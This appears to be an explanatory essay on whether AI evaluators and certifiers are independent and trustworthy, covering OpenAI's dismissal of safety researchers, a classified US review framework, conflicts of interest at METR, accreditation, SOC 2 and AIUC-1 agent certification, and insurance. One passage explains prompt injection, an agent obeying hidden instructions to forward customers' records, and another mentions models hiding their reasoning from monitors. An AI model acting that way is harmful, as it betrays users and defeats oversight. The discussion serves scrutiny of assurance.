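On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. It didn't say what information was involved.

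The researchers gave a different account in an open letter and on social media, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) summarises. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

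Both accounts of Korbak's dismissal could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break the rules about what to send it. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, an outsider would need to see the rules, what each researcher shared, and how OpenAI had treated people who made similar mistakes with other outside parties, such as suppliers. OpenAI has a legitimate reason not to publish confidential material, but it could let an independent reviewer examine the three cases and report whether the evidence supports its explanation.

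Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had put its data together and what the agents seemed to be doing. After seeing a colleague lose his job over contact with METR, a researcher might answer only the questions asked, leaving the evaluator unaware of what it had missed. The three researchers warned OpenAI of a similar effect in their letter, saying they feared its communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

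Clear rules on who may talk to an evaluator, and about what, would protect both sides. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research sets such rules, but it protects only people OpenAI has chosen. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI's safety work would have to tell OpenAI before telling Apollo anything important.

### The US government's unpublished framework

A government tester needn't worry about losing a client or upsetting a company that hosts it, but the public may still have to trust a process that no outsider can examine. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cyber capabilities of advanced AI. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well a model can find and exploit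 software flaws. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold for special treatment. Companies choose whether to submit their models for review before release.

The government finished the framework for these reviews by its deadline of 1 August and arranged to brief companies three days later. On the day of the briefing, the White House wouldn't tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta hadn't yet seen the details.

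Security is a good reason to keep the tests secret. If a hostile government knew which attacks the NSA could detect, it could concentrate on the others. Publishing the questions would also let developers train their models on them, and the tests would then measure very little.

On 9 September, five weeks after the briefing, 28 advocacy groups from across the political spectrum wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework, which was still unpublished. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but wanted the public to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller developers.

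The two sides disagree less than it first seems, because the security argument justifies secrecy about the tests but not about the whole document. The government could disclose who runs the reviews, how long they take, what happens to a model that crosses the threshold, and how a company can appeal, without telling an attacker anything useful. The exact threshold is a harder case, because it might reveal what the NSA considers dangerous.

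A White House official told Curi in September that companies understand what the framework requires. That doesn't help a hospital or a foreign government decide how far to trust an American review. Hickok, who opposes the order and runs a centre that campaigns for public accountability in AI policy, correctly points out that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She also cites news reports that the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models.

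The NSA also has its own interest in the models it examines. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at finding flaws is useful to it. According to Hickok, the order also gives the agency a say in which outside organisations get early access to the most capable models. An administration in a public quarrel with a developer, as this one was with Anthropic, could be tempted to treat that developer more harshly. None of this shows that the reviews are unfair, but without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether they are fair.

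### Rules for money, relationships and beliefs

An evaluator can have at least three kinds of independence, and it can have one without the others. *Financial independence* means that the evaluator doesn't gain or lose money depending on its verdict. *Social independence* means that its staff don't have friends, relatives or future employers at the company it evaluates. *Ideological independence* means that its beliefs don't decide the result in advance.

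Of Anthropic's two best-known evaluators, METR takes no fee but has close social ties to AI companies, while Accenture probably has fewer friends at Anthropic but is paid by it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also thinks evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but Arthur Andersen didn't depend on Enron either, and it still approved Enron's false accounts.

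The most detailed rules come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluations and includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest, which METR has used. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticises both the group and its rules in two essays. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among the forum's members and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that pay for evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) goes through the standard clause by clause.

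| Kind of independence | Existing rules | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees; Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in it; AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's stake | Donors who own shares in AI companies; the value of future access |
| Social | AEF-1's checklist covers staff who work for the developer at the same time; METR has a broader test of its own | Recent jobs, job offers, friends and siblings |
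| Ideological | Mostly none | Shared assumptions about which risks matter |

The checklist's question about employment is the easiest to criticise because it covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, METR could correctly answer "no" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman found this in METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required. But in the checklist for its earlier report on several developers, including OpenAI, METR didn't mention that one contributor had recently left OpenAI. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

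Disclosing a job offer is better than hiding it, but readers still can't tell how much the offer affected the verdict. An evaluator hoping to work at Anthropic could easily stay off that one company's assessment.

AEF-1 prohibits a developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly prohibit a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still owns a stake, Anthropic might gain from an unfavourable report on OpenAI. Under AEF-1, Goodfire would have to disclose the stake but could continue evaluating OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire's work.

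The loopholes Bak-Coleman identifies are mostly in AEF-1's specific questions. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover a sister's shares or a pending job offer if the evaluator chose to read it that way. But people are poor judges of their own conflicts, which is why a checklist needs specific questions. METR's policy has a better general test. Staff have to consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published the full details of a conflict. The test would be better still if someone outside METR applied it.

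Medical panels use experts with conflicts of interest in limited roles, an approach that could answer the argument that the pool of AI experts is too small to exclude them. Two American heart associations let a panel member with a tie to a relevant company discuss a treatment but not vote on recommendations affected by that tie. An evaluator could likewise let a former OpenAI engineer explain how OpenAI's monitoring works and have other people decide whether it is adequate.

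Disclosure rules are least effective at addressing conflicts that come from beliefs, because a belief can't be sold and doesn't expire after four years. Medical journal editors recognise intellectual beliefs as a possible source of conflict. METR does disclose its beliefs, stating on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. Critics of effective altruism worry that evaluators with this view will exaggerate the danger, while SE Gyges worries that METR's friendships will lead it to play the danger down. The same verdict can't do both, but METR's beliefs clearly affect what it chooses to study. A group that worried mainly about discrimination or lost jobs would ask Anthropic different questions.

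Replacing METR with a less ideological body would bring in other interests. Curi quotes the head of AI at Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that sells evaluations itself, who complains that many evaluations look only at performance. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models, but they would gain from finding fault with a competitor. Two evaluators with different loyalties, working from the same evidence, would be more informative than either alone. If METR and a firm with no ties to effective altruism both judged a risk to be low, their agreement would be harder to attribute to friendship or belief, though wanting to be invited back might still influence both.

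## What governments, insurers and business buyers rely on

A bank that wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions can protect itself in ways that ordinary users can't. Its customers will see a label at most, but the bank can refuse to buy until it has read the full audit report, name the auditors it will accept, and make the seller retest the agent after every major change. It can also require the seller to carry insurance.

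These protections partly replace trust. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a bank that can recover its losses is less vulnerable, so it may buy a certified agent even if it doubts the certificate. A dental practice buying the same agent will probably have to accept the seller's standard terms. The contract also protects the bank better than it protects the bank's customers, who may never learn that the agent gave them bad advice.

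A full report helps only buyers who know what to look for. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, advises executives to ask who carried out an assessment, how well qualified they were, and which safeguards they did and didn't test. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and certified Anthropic's management system. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, says buyers should also check which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. For example, an auditor might have tested an agent that could only read account balances, while the bank buying it plans to let it move money.

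### How a certificate travels

A buyer in Singapore may know nothing about the British firm that certified an American supplier. Accreditation is meant to let the buyer rely on the certificate anyway, a principle that UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, calls "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The certifier audits the supplier, a national accreditation body assesses the certifier, and the national bodies assess one another and agree to recognise each other's accreditations.

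The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run the recognition agreements for certifiers, and a sister organisation ran those for laboratories. A single body replaced both organisations on 1 January 2026 (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). Certifiers can probably keep using the old marks until January 2029 or later, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation* by ANAB, the American accreditation body.

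For AI, this chain exists mainly for management systems. ANAB first accredited a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba, and Singapore opened its own programme in February 2025. By September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more applying. In November, BSI became the first to receive UKAS accreditation.

UKAS's staff went to Britain, the United States, China and India to watch certifiers at work. Observation is better evidence of competence than paperwork, but a certifier that knows it is being watched has an incentive to be more thorough than usual. The engineers in Gujarat learned more about how auditors normally behave by repeating the auditors' readings unannounced.

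Mutual recognition also does not always make certificates equivalent. IAF called certificates "equally reliable" if the certifiers met the same standard as each other, and "equivalent" only if the certified organisations did too. A buyer comparing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from two countries should therefore check that the recognition agreement covers that standard.

BSI (2026) announced in March that it had become the first certifier to hold British, Dutch and American accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier would have little reason to hold several if one were enough everywhere. Some buyers may prefer an accreditor they know, or BSI may find all three useful in its advertising.

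The chain of oversight ends with accreditation bodies, which evaluate one another. American accounting firms also reviewed one another's work until Enron collapsed and Congress replaced that arrangement with a public inspector. Certifiers also have some choice of accreditor. Schellman, for example, already had ANAB's accreditation when it applied to UKAS. Peer evaluation should limit how lenient any one accreditor can be, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if standards slipped at all of them at once.

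Many verdicts on AI have no such chain behind them, as the table shows.

| Verdict | Who issues it | Who checks the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier such as BSI or Schellman | A national accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited |
| EU AI Act certificate | A notified body | A national authority, usually after accreditation |
| SOC 2 report on a supplier's controls | An accounting firm | The American accountants' institute, which governs the scheme |
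| AIUC-1 certificate for an AI agent | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | No outside accreditor |
| Review of a frontier developer | METR or a similar evaluator | No accreditor |

### What the UK government chose to certify

Britain has thought more carefully than most countries about how buyers could tell good AI auditors from bad ones. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government counted more than 524 companies selling *AI assurance*, its term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. They employed about 12,500 people and added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third parties made up a fairly small part of this market.

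Forecasts of the market's growth differ too widely to be a good basis for policy. The government expects the market to reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to adopting AI, an almost nineteenfold increase. But a director of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, spoke of sixfold growth over a decade in BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, an announcement that also gives the £18.8 billion figure.

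The roadmap names four barriers. The first is that the quality of assurance is hard to judge. Qualifications existed, but no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued them. The government also cites a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The second barrier is a shortage of people who understand machine learning, law and governance. The third is that companies are reluctant to show auditors confidential data, and some fear handing over more than the audit needs. The fourth is a lack of places where developers and auditors can work together on new methods.

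The government considered three ways to improve quality. It could certify the people who do the work, certify the processes they use, or have UKAS accredit their firms.

| Option | Main attraction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Certify professionals | Buyers can see that a firm employs qualified people | Training and qualifications barely exist |
| Certify processes | Different firms would test in a consistent way | Slow and costly, and best practice is still changing |
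| Accredit firms | A recognised mark that other countries may accept | Few standards to assess firms against |

The government chose to start with professionals. The case against certifying processes is convincing. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. A method for testing AI agents could be obsolete by the time it was approved. The government also worried that certifying a method would suggest experts agreed on it when they didn't.

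Professional certification addresses skill much more than incentives. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more pollution when someone other than the client assigned and paid them, so better-qualified auditors alone probably wouldn't have solved the problem. A code of ethics might help a little, because an auditor who could lose a professional licence has a reason to resist pressure from a paying client, but the British code will be voluntary.

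The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium began drafting the code in June 2026, along with a framework of the skills auditors need and guidance on what information they should get. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the consortium, which has an initial term of one year and includes BSI and UKAS. All three know the subject well and could gain business from a formal profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which doesn't sell certificates, is also a member. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium will probably propose a professional register but hasn't settled whether to rely on certification or registration in the longer term.

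Certification of auditors has moved faster. PECB, a company that certifies professionals, announced that UKAS had accredited it in August to certify auditors of AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 (PECB, 2026). This fills one of the gaps in the roadmap. But the qualification covers how organisations manage AI, so buyers shouldn't assume that an auditor who holds it can also find dangerous behaviour in a model.

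### SOC 2 and tests of AI agents

American companies often ask software suppliers for a *SOC 2* report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls, such as those for security and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria and is revising them, with comments due by 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

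SOC 2 doesn't cover some risks specific to AI agents. One is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. A bank's supplier could have excellent password controls and still sell an agent that follows a stranger's instructions to forward customers' records.

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC, a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, launched a combined service. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard. For AIUC-1, according to Schellman (2026), AIUC runs an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, while an audit firm collects evidence about the supplier's controls and writes the report. AIUC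 then issues the certificate and tests the agent again every quarter.

Quarterly retesting improves on a certificate that lasts a year, but a supplier that updates its agent every two weeks will still release about six versions between tests. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which of its products to submit. Documents alone can be enough to meet some of its controls on safety and social harm.

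The bigger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the AI agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies that charge the companies they rate. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage.

That reply is stronger than the usual appeal to reputation, but it depends on how much of the damage AIUC pays for. Suppose AIUC would earn $100,000 from certifying and insuring an agent that should have failed, and that the agent has a 5% chance of causing a $5 million claim. If AIUC pays the whole claim, its expected loss is $250,000 and it should refuse. If other insurers have agreed to pay 80% of any claim, its expected loss is $50,000, and it would profit on average from passing the agent. The incentive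 is also missing when a certified company doesn't buy the insurance, or when the people harmed can't make a claim.

### Should auditors of frontier AI need accreditation?

Desai argues that the White House accord has a serious gap because it doesn't set out who is qualified to assess an AI developer or what independence requires. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Accountants and security assessors have worked under rules like these for decades.

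Schellman would benefit if developers had to hire accredited firms, because it is already accredited. It was also the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, which Desai praises in the article. Schellman announced itself as the "First Accredited Auditor", but the accreditation came from AIUC, not from a national body such as ANAB. Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it assesses. Schellman's AIUC-1 service includes "certification guidance", which may only mean explaining the process, but a buyer would want to know whether it includes help with designing controls.

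Her argument doesn't depend on her motives, and much of it is right. The main objection is that accountants lack the expertise to judge frontier models. Deloitte, EY and PwC hoped to use their reputations from financial audits to win AI work, according to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025). But a firm can be excellent at checking revenue figures and still be unable to tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning. An accounting qualification would not have prepared someone to find the flaw that a METR employee found in Anthropic's monitoring.

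Desai largely accepts this. She thinks AI assurance needs both technical evaluators, who understand models, and assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence. In her view, neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. So the disagreement is mostly about what accreditation could achieve now. An accreditor has to assess competence against a standard, and no standard exists for auditing a frontier developer. If governments required accreditation immediately, they might exclude METR and admit firms whose accreditation covers only management systems.

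But accreditors can apply rules on independence before the science improves. An accreditor could check now whether METR keeps staff with job offers from Anthropic off its assessments of Anthropic, and whether someone outside the assessment team reviews its conclusions. The accreditor would have to state clearly that it had not judged METR's technical methods, because readers could easily assume the accreditation covered those too.

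### Do institutions actually rely on these verdicts?

There are many claims that governments, insurers and business buyers rely on AI assurance, but little good evidence that they do. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors want evidence of assurance before they invest, insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and procurement teams are starting to put AI governance into contracts. This is plausible, but techUK gives no figures for how often any of it happens, and its members include companies that sell assurance.

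*How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms' E&O Insurance* (Soupel, 2026) reports that insurers increasingly consider how a business uses AI when they set premiums and terms. By June 2025 some had begun to cover losses from faulty AI tools such as customer service chatbots, while others exclude harms from AI altogether. None of this shows that insurers trust auditors, because an insurer can ask a company how it uses AI without giving any weight to an auditor's certificate.

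The number of certifiers seeking accreditation is indirect evidence of demand. Nineteen organisations probably would not have gone through UKAS's assessments unless they expected customers to care about the result. But they could be wrong, and customers may want a certificate mainly to show that they took reasonable care.

Insurance prices would be more informative than what buyers tell a trade association. Suppose an insurer thinks an uncertified agent has a 4% chance of causing a $1 million claim in a year, and a certified one a 3% chance. Its expected claims fall from $40,000 to $30,000 with certification, so it could offer certified customers a discount of up to $10,000. An insurer that offered only $500 in a competitive market would probably have little faith in the certificate.

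Even a large insurance discount for certified companies wouldn't prove that the audits work. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, in which case their AI agents would cause fewer claims even if the auditors never found a fault. The insurer would still be right to offer the discount, because it only needs to know which customers are safer. But a bank that forces a careless supplier to get certified needs the audit itself to find problems, which it may not do.

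Insurers could help separate the two explanations by comparing the same companies' claims before and after certification. Insurance for AI agents is so new that few insurers can have enough claims to do this. The comparison would work best for common, fairly small losses, such as those from a chatbot promising refunds it shouldn't. Insurers would learn almost nothing this way about the rare disasters that worry METR.
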